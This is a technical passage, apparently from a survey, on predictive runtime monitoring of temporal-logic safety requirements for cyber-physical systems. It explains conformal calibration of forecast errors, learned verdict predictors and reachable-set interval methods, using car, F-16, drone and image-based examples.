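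The argument requires the runs to be interchangeable. Consecutive states of one drive are not interchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so each whole run counts as one calibration example. Cutting one long drive into nineteen pieces therefore does not generally produce nineteen calibration runs. The calibration runs must also be kept out of training, because a network usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on.

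The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs, so the coverage from any one small set can be noticeably lower. This coverage follows a beta distribution, whose parameters the survey gives. With 19 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, about 8% of calibration sets would yield a bound that covers fewer than 80% of new runs. The variation nearly disappears with thousands of calibration runs, but the guarantee still depends on new runs coming from the same source as the calibration runs.

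### Calibrating the error in robustness

The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues applies the quantile rule to robustness itself. For each calibration run, the predictor receives the states up to the present step and forecasts the rest. The score is

R = ρ(forecast) − ρ(actual),

where ρ(forecast) is the robustness of the observed states joined to the forecast, and ρ(actual) is the robustness of the recorded run. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. A negative score means that it was too pessimistic, which does no harm when the question is whether the car is safe.

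The rule gives a C such that R ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ. When this inequality holds, the actual robustness is at least ρ(forecast) − C. If ρ(forecast) is larger than C, this lower bound is positive, and the monitor can issue a certificate that the formula is met, with an error probability of at most δ.

In the car example, the requirement to keep at least 2 m had a predicted robustness of 1.2. Suppose that nineteen held-out drives gave these scores, in metres:

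−1.1, −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.5

For δ = 0.1, C is the 18th smallest score, 0.8. The actual robustness is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the monitor certifies the distance requirement. For δ = 0.05, p rises to 19 and C becomes 1.5, the error of the worst drive. The lower bound falls to −0.3, so the monitor does not certify the requirement, although the forecast is the same.

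For δ = 0.1, the guarantee is that in at most 10% of all runs, the monitor certifies a car that then breaks the formula. The error rate among only the runs it certifies can be higher than 10%.

The car may still meet a formula that the monitor cannot certify. To certify a violation, the monitor must calibrate the negated formula, whose scores measure how much too pessimistic the forecasts were. The recovery requirement had a predicted robustness of −0.2 m, so its negation has 0.2 m, and the monitor can certify a violation only if C for the negation is below 0.2 m. Otherwise the requirement stays undecided. Like a monitor that judges only observed states, this one outputs "met", "broken" or "undecided", but it can give the first two earlier, and they carry an error probability.

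A new formula requires new scores but no new training. The engineer runs the stored forecasts and recordings through the new formula and sorts the results. The same applies when the forecast is made at a different time, except that the predictor must also produce forecasts from that time. However, each certificate has its own error probability, so if two direct certificates, one for distance and one for recovery, each have δ = 0.1, at least one of them could be wrong in up to 20% of runs.

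### Calibrating the error in each state

The indirect method first bounds the error of each predicted state, then computes the worst robustness compatible with those bounds. A failed certificate therefore shows which step or predicate caused the failure. The direct method does not show this because it gives only a single number for the whole formula.

The score at step τ (tau) is the distance between the predicted and actual states. The quantile rule turns the scores at each step into a radius C(τ), and the actual state should lie in a ball of that radius around the predicted one. The formula depends on several states, so all of them must lie in their balls. If each of H states falls outside its ball with probability at most δ/H, the probability that at least one does is at most H × δ/H = δ, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their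 probabilities. Lindemann and colleagues therefore apply the quantile rule at each step with δ/H in place of δ.

For every predicate and every predicted step, the monitor then finds the lowest value of h in the ball. For the predicate "gap ≥ 2", this is the predicted value of h minus the radius. For other functions, finding it may require solving an optimisation problem or using a simpler bound. If h changes by at most L per unit of movement in the state, its lowest value in the ball is at least the predicted value minus L times the radius. Observed states need no ball. The usual minimum and maximum rules combine these lowest values into a lower bound for the whole formula.

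The formula must contain no "not", because a lower bound on h gives no lower bound on −h. This doesn't limit what can be expressed, because every negation can be moved inward until it is absorbed into a predicate. For example, "not always" becomes "eventually not", and "not (speed ≥ 15)" becomes a predicate of its own with h = 15 − speed.

The distance requirement needs four predicted steps, so at δ = 0.1 each step gets 0.1/4 = 0.025. Nineteen runs are no longer enough, since p would be ⌈20 × 0.975⌉ = 20. The smallest sufficient set has 39 runs, for which p = 40 × 0.975 = 39. This is the last place in the list, so the radius at each step is the largest error in the calibration set. Suppose that twenty further drives bring the total to 39, with the largest errors shown here:

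| Step | 0 (observed) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast gap (m) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Largest error in 39 runs (m) | none | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lowest gap within the bound (m) | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Lowest value of gap − 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The smallest entry in the bottom row is −0.4, so the indirect method does not certify the forecast, although the direct method did. The table also shows that only step 4 is in doubt, so a planner could, for example, brake a little earlier to widen the gap at that step.

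Another advantage of the indirect method is that, if every state lies in its ball, the lower bounds for all formulas over those steps are correct at the same time. An engineer can test ten requirements on the same forecast and still have a total error probability of δ. With the direct method, ten separate certificates would each need an error probability of δ/10 to keep the same total.

### An aircraft and two lane-keeping controllers

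Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on their simulated F-16. It had to stay at or above 750 m for 200 steps (two seconds) while manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. They used 1,520 runs to train a network that predicts altitude from past altitudes, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05. The predictions began at step 230 of each run.

For the direct method, C was the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 scores. The bound on the error in robustness held in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. Neither method certified a run that then broke the requirement. The indirect method gave visibly lower estimates of robustness.

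Much of that difference comes from the division by H. With 200 steps, each step gets an error probability of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The quantile rule gives

p = ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = ⌈5,679.58⌉ = 5,680,

which is the last place in the list. So even with more than five thousand calibration runs, the radius at every step was the largest error anyone had recorded at that step, and a single freak run could set it. The method needs 3,999 runs to give any finite bound here, and 7,999 before it can leave out the largest error.

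The radius also depends on the sampling rate. If the same two seconds contained 20 steps instead of 200, each step would get an error probability of 0.0025, p would be 5,667, and the radius at each step could exclude the 13 largest errors. The aircraft would behave the same way, and its altitude changes so little in a hundredth of a second that the 180 extra steps in the original version add almost no information. Dividing the error probability by H nevertheless treats each one as a separate chance to fail.

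The driving study used the CARLA driving simulator and two neural-network controllers that had to keep a car in its lane through a long left turn. One controller imitated recorded driving. The other used a control barrier function, a function of the state that defines a safe region and limits the controller to actions that keep the car inside it. Each controller had 1,000 runs, with 700 for training the predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. CARLA runs in real time, which makes calibration data slow to collect, so Lindemann and colleagues evaluated only the direct method. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the indirect method could have covered at most ten predicted steps.

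For each controller, the same predictor was used to test both lane-keeping formulas. One limits how far the car can deviate from the centre of the lane, and the other requires it to return to the centre within a set time.

| Controller | Formula | Test runs in which the error bound held | Certified runs that broke the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Deviation limit | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Imitation | Return to centre | 98 of 100 | 1 |
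| Barrier function | Deviation limit | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Barrier function | Return to centre | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The four coverage figures average exactly 95%. The lowest, 92%, is well within the range expected by chance with 100 test runs and one fixed calibration set of 200.

These results support the claim about coverage but give less information about how useful the monitor is. Lindemann and colleagues report the last column as the number of runs in which "certified" implied "formula met", for example 99 of 100. That implication is also true whenever the monitor issues no certificate. A monitor that never certified anything would score 100 of 100, and so would one that certified every run of a system that never failed. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how many test runs broke the formula and how many of those the monitor left uncertified. The paper shows predicted and actual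 robustness in scatter plots but does not give either count. The table implies only a minimum number of violations. For instance, at least two of the barrier-function runs must have broken the second formula, but the F-16 figures don't imply any violations.

The 2024 survey repeats the aircraft experiment with a more demanding formula, which requires the aircraft to stay above 100 feet and to keep its speed at or below 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. Lindemann and colleagues ran the test 500 times, each time drawing a fresh set of 700 calibration runs and 200 test runs. This matches the guarantee better than using a single fixed calibration set, because the guarantee is an average over such sets. The direct method's coverage was 0.934, which is below the target of 0.95, but by a small enough margin to be chance. The indirect method again covered far more than 95% of the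 runs and gave looser bounds, although in this experiment it did not divide δ by H.

### One score for the whole forecast

The division by H is wasteful because forecast errors at different steps tend to occur in the same runs. If a model misses sudden braking at step 2, it will probably be wrong at steps 3 and 4 as well. Adding the failure probabilities for each step counts this run three times.

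The remedy is to give each run a single score that covers all its steps, namely the largest error over the forecast. Only one application of the quantile rule is then necessary, with the full δ. Errors usually grow with time, though, so a plain maximum would nearly always come from the last step, and its bound would then apply to the first step too, where the model is much more accurate. Each error therefore has to be scaled before the maximum is taken:

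R = max over τ of error(τ)/s(τ)

Here s(τ) is a typical size for the error at step τ. If C is the quantile of R, the radius at step τ is C × s(τ), and with probability at least 1 − δ the error stays within the radius at every step simultaneously.

In the car example, suppose separate recordings gave scales of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m for the four predicted steps. With 39 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, C is now the 36th smallest score instead of the largest. If that score is 1.4, the radii are 0.28, 0.56, 0.84 and 1.12 m. The gap at step 4 could be as low as 3.2 − 1.12 = 2.08 m, so the monitor now certifies the distance requirement, with 0.08 m to spare. Nine calibration runs, in addition to those used for the scales, would have been enough for a finite bound.

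The scales need separate runs because adjusting them to the calibration runs would make those runs' scores unusually small, and the new run would no longer be interchangeable with them. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, set aside part of the calibration data for this purpose. They multiply each error by a weight instead of dividing it by a scale, and search for the weights that minimise the (1 − δ) quantile of the score. The weights must sum to one, since otherwise the search could reduce the score by shrinking every weight. They also show that an easier optimisation problem, without the yes-or-no variables of the original, reaches the same optimal value. Solving the easier problem took 0.2 seconds on average in their pedestrian example.

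Their comparison with the δ/H method used δ = 0.05 and 100 random divisions of the data. For pedestrians in a simulator, forecast 20 steps ahead, the single score covered 95.58% of runs and the δ/H method 99.45%. For the altitude of an F-16, forecast 25 steps ahead, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Coverage above the 95% target is no benefit here, because it comes from larger regions, which lead to fewer certificates. The single score shrank the regions more for pedestrians than for the aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to rare but very large errors in the pedestrian forecasts, which affect an extreme quantile much more than a moderate one.

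The smallest calibration sets that give a finite bound show how fast the cost of dividing by H grows:

| Example | δ | Predicted steps | One score per run | Separate bound per step with δ/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, distance requirement | 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 39 |
| Pedestrians | 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 399 |
| F-16, 10 steps per second | 0.05 | 25 | 19 | 499 |
| F-16, 100 steps per second | 0.05 | 200 | 19 | 3,999 |

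The same idea can cover repeated forecasts. The F-16 experiment tested one forecast per run, at a fixed step. A monitor in use would make a new forecast at every step, so even if each forecast has an error probability of 0.05, the probability of at least one mistake during the run can be larger. Scoring each calibration run by its worst error over all forecasting times gives a bound that holds for the whole run. In their 2026 work on monitoring from camera images, Hoxha and colleagues report results for calibration by episode and for calibration at a random time, both at an error probability of 0.10.

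### Bounding predicates instead of states

Even without the division by H, the indirect method's bound is loose because the monitor assumes that every predicate takes its worst value at every step, even if no actual run could combine those values. Forecast errors that do not matter to the requirement also loosen the bound. If the state includes the leader's speed, for example, a bad forecast of that speed enlarges the ball and so lowers the bound on the gap.

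*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that calibrates predicates instead of states. For each predicate and each step, the method subtracts the actual value of h from the predicted value and divides by a scale from separate runs. The largest result is the run's score. An error in the leader's speed then has no effect on a predicate about the gap, and an error in the safe direction, such as a gap larger than predicted, does not raise the score. The output still shows which predicate is in doubt and when, but each new predicate requires new calibration, which is not needed with a bound on the states.

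They compared the methods on simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones flying past 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach its goal and stay in contact with an observer, in some cases through other drones. Each repetition used 500 calibration runs. The computing times for five drones, without the time for the forecasts themselves, were:

| What is calibrated | Calibration, 500 runs (s) | Checking one new run (s) |
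|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole formula (direct) | 22.6 | 0.05 |
| States, with one scaled score | 0.09 | 3.14 |
| Predicates, with one scaled score | 11.4 | 0.09 |

Calibrating states takes almost no computation in advance, but every new run then requires a search for the worst point in each ball. With ten drones, that search took 7.8 seconds per run, too long for a monitor that must return a result within a second. The direct method and the predicate version do most of their computation before the system starts. Their checking times also roughly doubled between five and ten drones, but stayed below 0.2 seconds.

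Zhao and colleagues also compared predictors, testing a long short-term memory network against two other common kinds of neural network, a convolutional network and a transformer. The drones flew slightly slower in the test runs than in the calibration runs, and the bounds included a correction for this. The target coverage was 70%. In a single experiment with 100 test runs, the direct method reached 78% with the long short-term memory network, 69% with the convolutional network and 87% with the transformer, while both indirect versions reached 100% with all three. The transformer had the largest forecast errors and produced the lowest bounds on robustness. A poor predictor therefore left the coverage near or above its target but made the certificates harder to obtain. The 100% coverage shows that even the improved indirect versions can be much more cautious than requested.

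On this evidence, the direct method is better for a single fixed formula because it needs few calibration runs, checks new runs quickly and gives the tightest bounds. The indirect versions are better when someone needs to know which part of the formula is at risk, and bounds on the states are better when many formulas are checked against the same forecast.

### Sampling many forecasts

All these methods start from a single forecast, but many learned models are stochastic, so they produce a different future each time they run from the same observed states. With such a model, one can sample N futures, test the formula on each and count the violations. If 4 of 200 sampled futures bring the gap below 2 m, the estimated violation rate is 2%.

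When none of the samples violates the formula, the estimate is zero, but the model's true violation rate q may not be. The probability that N independent samples all satisfy the formula is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 sampled futures without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, each of which requires a full run of the model.

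This bound applies to the rate of violations in the model's generated futures, which can differ from the real rate. Suppose that in 2% of real situations like the present one the leader brakes hard and the gap falls below 2 m, but that the training data contained no hard braking and the model never generates any. Then 3,000 sampled futures will show no violation, and the calculation will put the rate below 0.1%. More samples would push that figure further below the real rate. The quantile rule avoids this error because its scores compare forecasts with recorded outcomes. If hard braking occurs in 2% of the calibration runs, those runs get large scores, and whether they affect C depends on δ.

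Sampling has the advantage that the allowance can depend on the situation, because sampled futures spread out more when the model's predicted uncertainty is higher. With one forecast and one value of C, the direct method subtracts the same allowance in every situation, for example 0.8 m both on an empty road and in dense traffic.

A monitor can combine the two approaches by using the fifth-lowest robustness among 100 sampled futures as the predicted robustness. Calibration is the same as in the direct method, with the score equal to this value minus the actual robustness. The guarantee still holds because the ranking argument does not depend on how the predicted number was produced. If calibration gives C = 0.4, for example, the monitor subtracts 0.4 from the predicted robustness to get a lower bound. On an empty road, the samples lie close together and the fifth-lowest robustness is 1.0,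 so the lower bound is 0.6 and the monitor issues a certificate. In dense traffic, the samples may have the same average but a fifth-lowest value of 0.3, which gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the monitor withholds the certificate.

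## Predicting the verdict directly

A network can learn to output the verdict, the probability that the formula holds, or the robustness directly from the current state or the most recent camera images, without forecasting future states. By contrast, a monitor that samples a hundred futures computes hundreds of states and keeps one number, such as the fifth-lowest robustness. Even a single forecast for the distance requirement contains four gaps, and only the smallest affects the result.

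Almost all the computation then happens before the system starts. At run time the monitor only evaluates one small network, which can take a millisecond or less. A forecasting model has to learn to predict the leader's speed and the gap at step 1, even though neither affects the verdict if the gap is smallest at step 4. A network trained on the verdict can ignore them without becoming less accurate. But every training example needs a correct verdict, so someone has to find out what happens after thousands of different states.

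### Classifying states as safe or unsafe

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues trained networks of this kind for systems that combine continuous change with switches between modes, such as a cruise controller. For each state, the network predicts whether the system can reach an unsafe state within time T. If the system cannot, every trajectory from that state satisfies "always safe up to time T".

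The training labels come from a model of the system. If the system is deterministic, one simulation from a state gives its label. Otherwise, a solver tries to prove that no trajectory from the state reaches the unsafe region, and if that fails, it tries to prove that at least one does. In some systems few states lead to the unsafe region, so Phan and colleagues also ran the model backwards from unsafe states to collect more examples of them.

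The tests covered six systems, including a quadcopter, a helicopter and a car's powertrain. The main networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained in seconds on 20,000 labelled states, and classified a state in about a millisecond. The best classifier for each system correctly classified 99.25% to 99.98% of fresh test states. The two hardest systems, the helicopter and the powertrain, needed a million training states to reach this accuracy. With 20,000, the same type of network reached 98.49% for the helicopter and 96.68% for the powertrain.

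The dangerous mistake is to label a state safe when the system can reach an unsafe one. The best classifiers made this mistake on at most 0.33% of test states. Because that is a share of all states, a rate of 0.33% would mean missing 3.3% of the dangerous ones if one state in ten were dangerous. To reduce these mistakes, Phan and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to search for states the network wrongly labelled safe, then retrained it on them. For three systems, the search found no more after five to ten rounds, though false alarms rose slightly. For the powertrain, 150 rounds only lowered the rate from 0.33% to 0.15%.

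The statistical guarantee in this work applies to the classifier's overall accuracy and does not show which individual verdicts to doubt. Phan and colleagues sampled new states until they had enough evidence to accept or reject the claim that this accuracy was at least 99.7%, with a 1% chance of error either way. One type of network passed on all four systems they tested this way.

Neural Predictive Monitoring, which Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses conformal prediction for this purpose. The labels still come from a model checker and the network still outputs yes or no, but the monitor turns this output into a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, a calibration state's score can be one minus the probability the network assigned to its true label. If the quantile rule yields C = 0.7, the set contains every label with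 probability at least 0.3. When the network assigns "safe" a probability of 0.9, the set contains only "safe". When that probability is 0.6, the set contains both labels and the verdict is undecided.

### Predicting a range of robustness

*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) points out that the earlier method handles only reachability and works poorly on random systems. In a random system, the same state can lead to either outcome, so it has no single correct label. The paper's method, Quantitative Predictive Monitoring, accepts any STL formula and predicts a range for the formula's robustness.

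To make the training data, they sample states, simulate 50 futures from each and compute the robustness of every future. The network receives a state and outputs three quantiles of the robustness: the values below which 5%, 50% and 95% of the futures lie. It learns them by quantile regression, which penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the quantile at level a, with actual robustness y and predicted value ŷ, the loss is

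- a × (y − ŷ) if y is at least ŷ,
- (1 − a) × (ŷ − y) if y is below ŷ.

At a = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction 1 m too high and 0.05 for one 1 m too low, so minimising the average loss favours low predictions. Let F be the share of futures below ŷ. Raising ŷ slightly increases the average loss at the rate (1 − a)F and reduces it at the rate a(1 − F). These rates are equal when F = a, so the best prediction has a share a of the futures below it.

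A range is most useful when the possible futures differ sharply. Suppose the leader brakes in half of them, which brings the gap down to 1.5 m, and accelerates in the other half, where the gap never falls below 5 m. A model that forecasts the average gap never predicts less than 3.25 m, so its forecast meets the 2 m requirement. But the 5% quantile of the robustness is −0.5 m, which shows that the requirement can be violated.

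The learned quantiles can be wrong for new states, so the method corrects them with calibration runs. The score of a run is

E = max(q_low − y, y − q_high),

where q_low and q_high are the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles. E is the distance by which the actual robustness falls outside the predicted range, and it is negative if the value lies inside. The conformal quantile rule turns these scores into a correction τ, and the final range runs from q_low − τ to q_high + τ. If the network predicts 0.3 to 1.9 m and τ is 0.2, the range is 0.1 to 2.1 m. All of it is positive, so the monitor expects the car to meet the requirement. A predicted range of 0.1 to 2.4 m becomes −0.1 to 2.6 m, which leaves the verdict undecided. If the network was too cautious on the calibration runs, τ is negative and the range shrinks.

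### Coverage and wrong verdicts

Cairoli and colleagues tested the method with δ = 0.1 on simulations of anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, buildings with several heated rooms and networks of genes. They simulated 500 futures from each test state to find the true range. The corrected ranges had coverage between 88.0% and 91.6% in the main results, close to the 90% target. The monitors gave a wrong verdict for at most 4% of the test states. The ranges were on average 34% wider than the true ones, but 170% wider for one anaesthesia requirement. For that requirement, the monitor left 14.5% of the states undecided even though their outcome was clear. The network runs in microseconds on a graphics processor, but preparing it took up to about 20 hours of simulation and between 30 minutes and 6 hours of training.

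A monitor whose predicted ranges have the intended coverage can still call unsafe states safe. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) reports an anaesthesia monitor whose ranges covered 98.19% of outcomes before calibration and never led to a wrong verdict. Calibration narrowed the ranges until they covered 89.79%, as intended, and the monitor then wrongly called 3.5% of the states safe.

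Rare violations cause a related problem. If 90% of runs meet the formula, a monitor can reach 90% coverage with ranges that are right for all of those runs and wrong for every violation. The 2025 work therefore computes separate corrections for runs that meet the formula and runs that break it. Another variant gives weight only to the ten calibration points nearest to the current state, to fit the correction to local conditions. This correction has to be computed at run time, and the guarantee for an individual state is only approximate.

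| Requirement | Calibration | Correct (%) | Needlessly undecided (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Standard | 96.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| | Separate for violations | 93.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| | Nearest points | 98.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Temperature in one of four rooms | Standard | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Separate for violations | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| | Nearest points | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Three moving agents avoid collisions | Standard | 69.0 | 27.0 | 4.0 |
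| | Separate for violations | 39.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| | Nearest points | 68.5 | 26.0 | 5.5 |

Separate calibration removed most of the wrong verdicts, but for the room it made the monitor useless. The correction has to be very large when there are few violations to calibrate on. The collision monitor received only the agents' positions, not their velocities, which may explain why its verdicts were often undecided.

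The 2025 work also gives a range for chance variation in coverage, from 89.6% to 90.3% for the smaller systems. This calculation treats 50,000 simulated futures as independent, but they start from only 1,000 states, and futures from the same state share the network's error there. Treating only the states as independent would widen the range to about 88% to 92%. The correct width is probably somewhere between the two.

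### A new network for each formula

A state predictor can be used to check many formulas, but a network trained on one formula can be used only for that one. If the required distance changes from 2 m to 2.5 m, the engineer can subtract 0.5 from the predicted robustness, but a new deadline or condition requires new labels and retraining. Cairoli and colleagues concede this lack of flexibility, but argue that specialisation also makes the monitor accurate. They also show how to combine existing monitors with "and", "or" and "not".

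One option is to combine the predicted ranges using the interval rules of Deshmukh and colleagues, then calibrate the result on runs scored with the combined formula. This needs no new training. In the 2023 experiments, the combined ranges were on average 10% wider than the true ones, compared with 12.5% for networks trained on the combined formula, so combining the monitors did not reduce precision.

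The other option, the union of the two ranges, needs no new calibration. It does not always keep the coverage of the original monitors, although Cairoli and colleagues state that it does. Suppose that both ranges run from 0 to 1 m, that the distance robustness is −1 m in 10% of runs, and that the recovery robustness is −1 m in a different 10%. Each range has 90% coverage, but the robustness of the conjunction is −1 m in 20% of runs, so the union covers only 80%. This problem did not arise in the reported experiments, where the unions covered between 90.6% and 94.0%.

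Neither option works for temporal operators. Running a monitor for "at least 2 m over steps 0 to 4" twice cannot extend the check to step 8, because the second run needs the state at step 4, which would require a forecast. Training one network on a set of temporal formulas avoids training a separate network for each, but the engineer still has to choose the set in advance.

Like the direct method of calibrating forecasts, the network gives a single result for the whole formula, without showing why a verdict is bad. Separate monitors for distance and recovery would identify which requirement is at risk, but not at which step. The 2025 version can also predict time robustness, the margin measured in time steps.

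### Predicting the chance of safety from images

The monitors described so far mostly receive physical quantities such as positions or temperatures. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) studied systems whose controllers act directly on camera images, where such quantities are not available. They compared single networks that map images directly to a verdict with composite predictors, which make a forecast and then derive the verdict from it. They note that the single networks must be completely retrained whenever the prediction horizon changes.

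*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) extends the comparison. Its predictors take the latest images and the controller's actions, and estimate the chance that the system will be safe k steps later. Safety here is a predicate on that one future state, not a formula over the trajectory, so a car that leaves the track at step 30 and is back on it at step 60 counts as safe for k = 60, although it has violated "always on the track".

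The composite predictors in the main comparison use a world model, a learned dynamics model that works from images. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector called a latent state, and a forecaster predicts later latent states. A separate network, the evaluator, then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues tested four single networks and four composite predictors on three systems: a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "donkey car" that must stay in its lane.

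The table gives the best result of each group, so different cells may come from different predictors. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe cases that the predictor labels safe. The last two columns show how often the predictor labels an unsafe case safe.

| System | Steps ahead | F1, single (%) | F1, composite (%) | Unsafe called safe, single (%) | Unsafe called safe, composite (%) |
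|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 25.48 | 16.75 |
| | 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 | 35.30 | 23.98 |
| | 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 | 42.80 | 34.29 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 5.31 | 3.09 |
| | 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 | 22.27 | 16.92 |
| | 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 | 34.39 | 28.28 |
| Donkey car | 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 24.89 | 28.87 |
| | 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 31.29 | 27.23 |
| | 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 38.66 | 36.71 |

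Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better, especially over long horizons, because forecasting and judging are easier to learn separately. The F1 scores only partly support this. The composite group scores higher in four of the nine comparisons, lower in one, and the same to two decimal places in the other four, which is odd for separately trained networks. For the racing car at 180 steps, three of the four composite predictors scored below all the single-network predictors. Only the one that combined a transformer with an encoder using a fixed set of codes did better. The error rates in the last two columns are stronger evidence for forecasting first, with the composite group lower in eight of nine comparisons. But at the longest horizons, even the best predictors missed between 28% and 37% of the unsafe cases.

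Predicted probabilities were more reliable than yes-or-no labels. To check them, Mao and colleagues group the predictions by value and compare the average predicted chance of safety in each group with the share of cases that were safe. The weighted average difference is the calibration error. For a single convolutional network on the racing car at 180 steps, adjusting the probabilities on held-out data reduced this error from 0.139 to 0.009. On the donkey car at 90 steps, it fell from 0.280 to 0.075. A small calibration error does not make a prediction informative, since always predicting the overall share of safe cases would give an error of zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 or 0), also penalises uninformative predictions. For the donkey car network, it was still 0.216 after adjustment, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction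 of 0.5.

Conformal prediction then bounds the calibration error. The method repeatedly draws samples from each group, computes the difference between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of safe cases, and applies the quantile rule to those differences. With a target of 95%, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of tests, and their average size was between 0.04 and 0.09. An output of "0.80 ± 0.09" therefore describes the average over a group of similar predictions and does not bound the chance of safety for a single image.

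Another weakness of composite predictors is that the evaluator must classify forecast images, which can look unlike real ones. The standard image evaluator had an F1 score of 99.56% on real racing images but only 63.94% on strongly distorted forecasts, where it misclassified 52.78% of the unsafe images as safe. Mao and colleagues reduced that rate to 7.07% by adjusting the evaluator during use, without new labels, to give consistent outputs for altered copies of the same image.

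They also tried single networks that predict the time until the first violation. That prediction could be used to check "always safe" for any deadline without retraining, but these networks performed poorly.

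## Bounding every future the model allows

A forecast describes one future. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 6.0 m and is closing by 0.8 m per step. A model that keeps this closing speed constant predicts gaps of 6.0, 5.2, 4.4, 3.6 and 2.8 m, so the forecast meets the 2 m requirement over steps 0 to 4 with 0.8 m to spare. But the closing speed rises if the leader brakes, and if it can change by up to 0.2 m per step at every step, the gap at step 4 could be as small as 1.6 m. A hundred sampled futures might not include that case.

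The alternative is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time under stated assumptions, and to certify the formula only if it holds throughout that set. Reachable sets are computed from the possible future behaviour of the leader, the follower and the model, whereas the indirect conformal method uses past errors to form balls around a single forecast.

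### Pushing a set forward

In principle, the calculation applies every permitted action and disturbance to every state in the current set, and the results form the next set. Because there are infinitely many results, a program keeps a simple shape that contains them all, such as one interval for each component of the state. For the two cars, the smallest gap at the next step is the smallest gap now minus the highest closing speed, and the largest gap is the largest gap now minus the lowest closing speed. The range of closing speeds grows by 0.2 at each end.

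| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed (m per step) | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Gap (m) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 4.6 | 3.0 to 4.2 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Gap − 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 | −0.4 to 2.0 |

When the model is a neural network, the program passes the intervals through one layer at a time. Multiplying an interval by a positive weight keeps its lower and upper ends in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them.

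Separate intervals don't record how gap and closing speed are related. At step 3, they allow a gap of 4.2 m together with a closing speed of 1.4, although the gap can be that large only if the closing speed has been falling. This does no harm here, because the smallest gap does occur with the highest closing speed. But if the follower brakes harder at small gaps, the program also has to consider a high closing speed with the weak braking used at large gaps, which makes the sets larger than necessary. The sets still contain every future, so any certificate the monitor issues remains valid, but it issues fewer.

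### Testing a formula on sets

In the intervals of Deshmukh and colleagues, an unseen state can take any value the sensor can report. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) applies the same minimum and maximum rules to a sequence of sets. Each predicate returns an interval that contains every value of h over the set at that step. For the distance requirement above, the robustness interval is −0.4 to 2.0.

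An interval that lies entirely at or above zero certifies the formula, one entirely below zero refutes it, and any other leaves it undecided. The same sets give all three verdicts for different minimum gaps:

| Minimum gap over steps 0 to 4 | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.1 to 2.5 | certified |
| 2 m | −0.4 to 2.0 | undecided |
| 4.5 m | −2.9 to −0.5 | refuted |

Baird and colleagues prove that every trajectory inside the sets has a robustness within the computed interval, so either definite verdict, when given, is correct for all of them.

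Predicates can also be uncertain. For example, the braking distance v²/(2a) depends on the deceleration a, which varies with how wet the road is. If a is between 2 and 4 m/s² and the closing speed is 4 m/s, the braking distance is between 2 and 4 m. At a gap of 7 m, h = gap − 2 − v²/(2a) is between 1 and 3, so the car can stop in time whether the road is wet or dry. At 5 m, h is between −1 and 1, so the monitor cannot reach a verdict.

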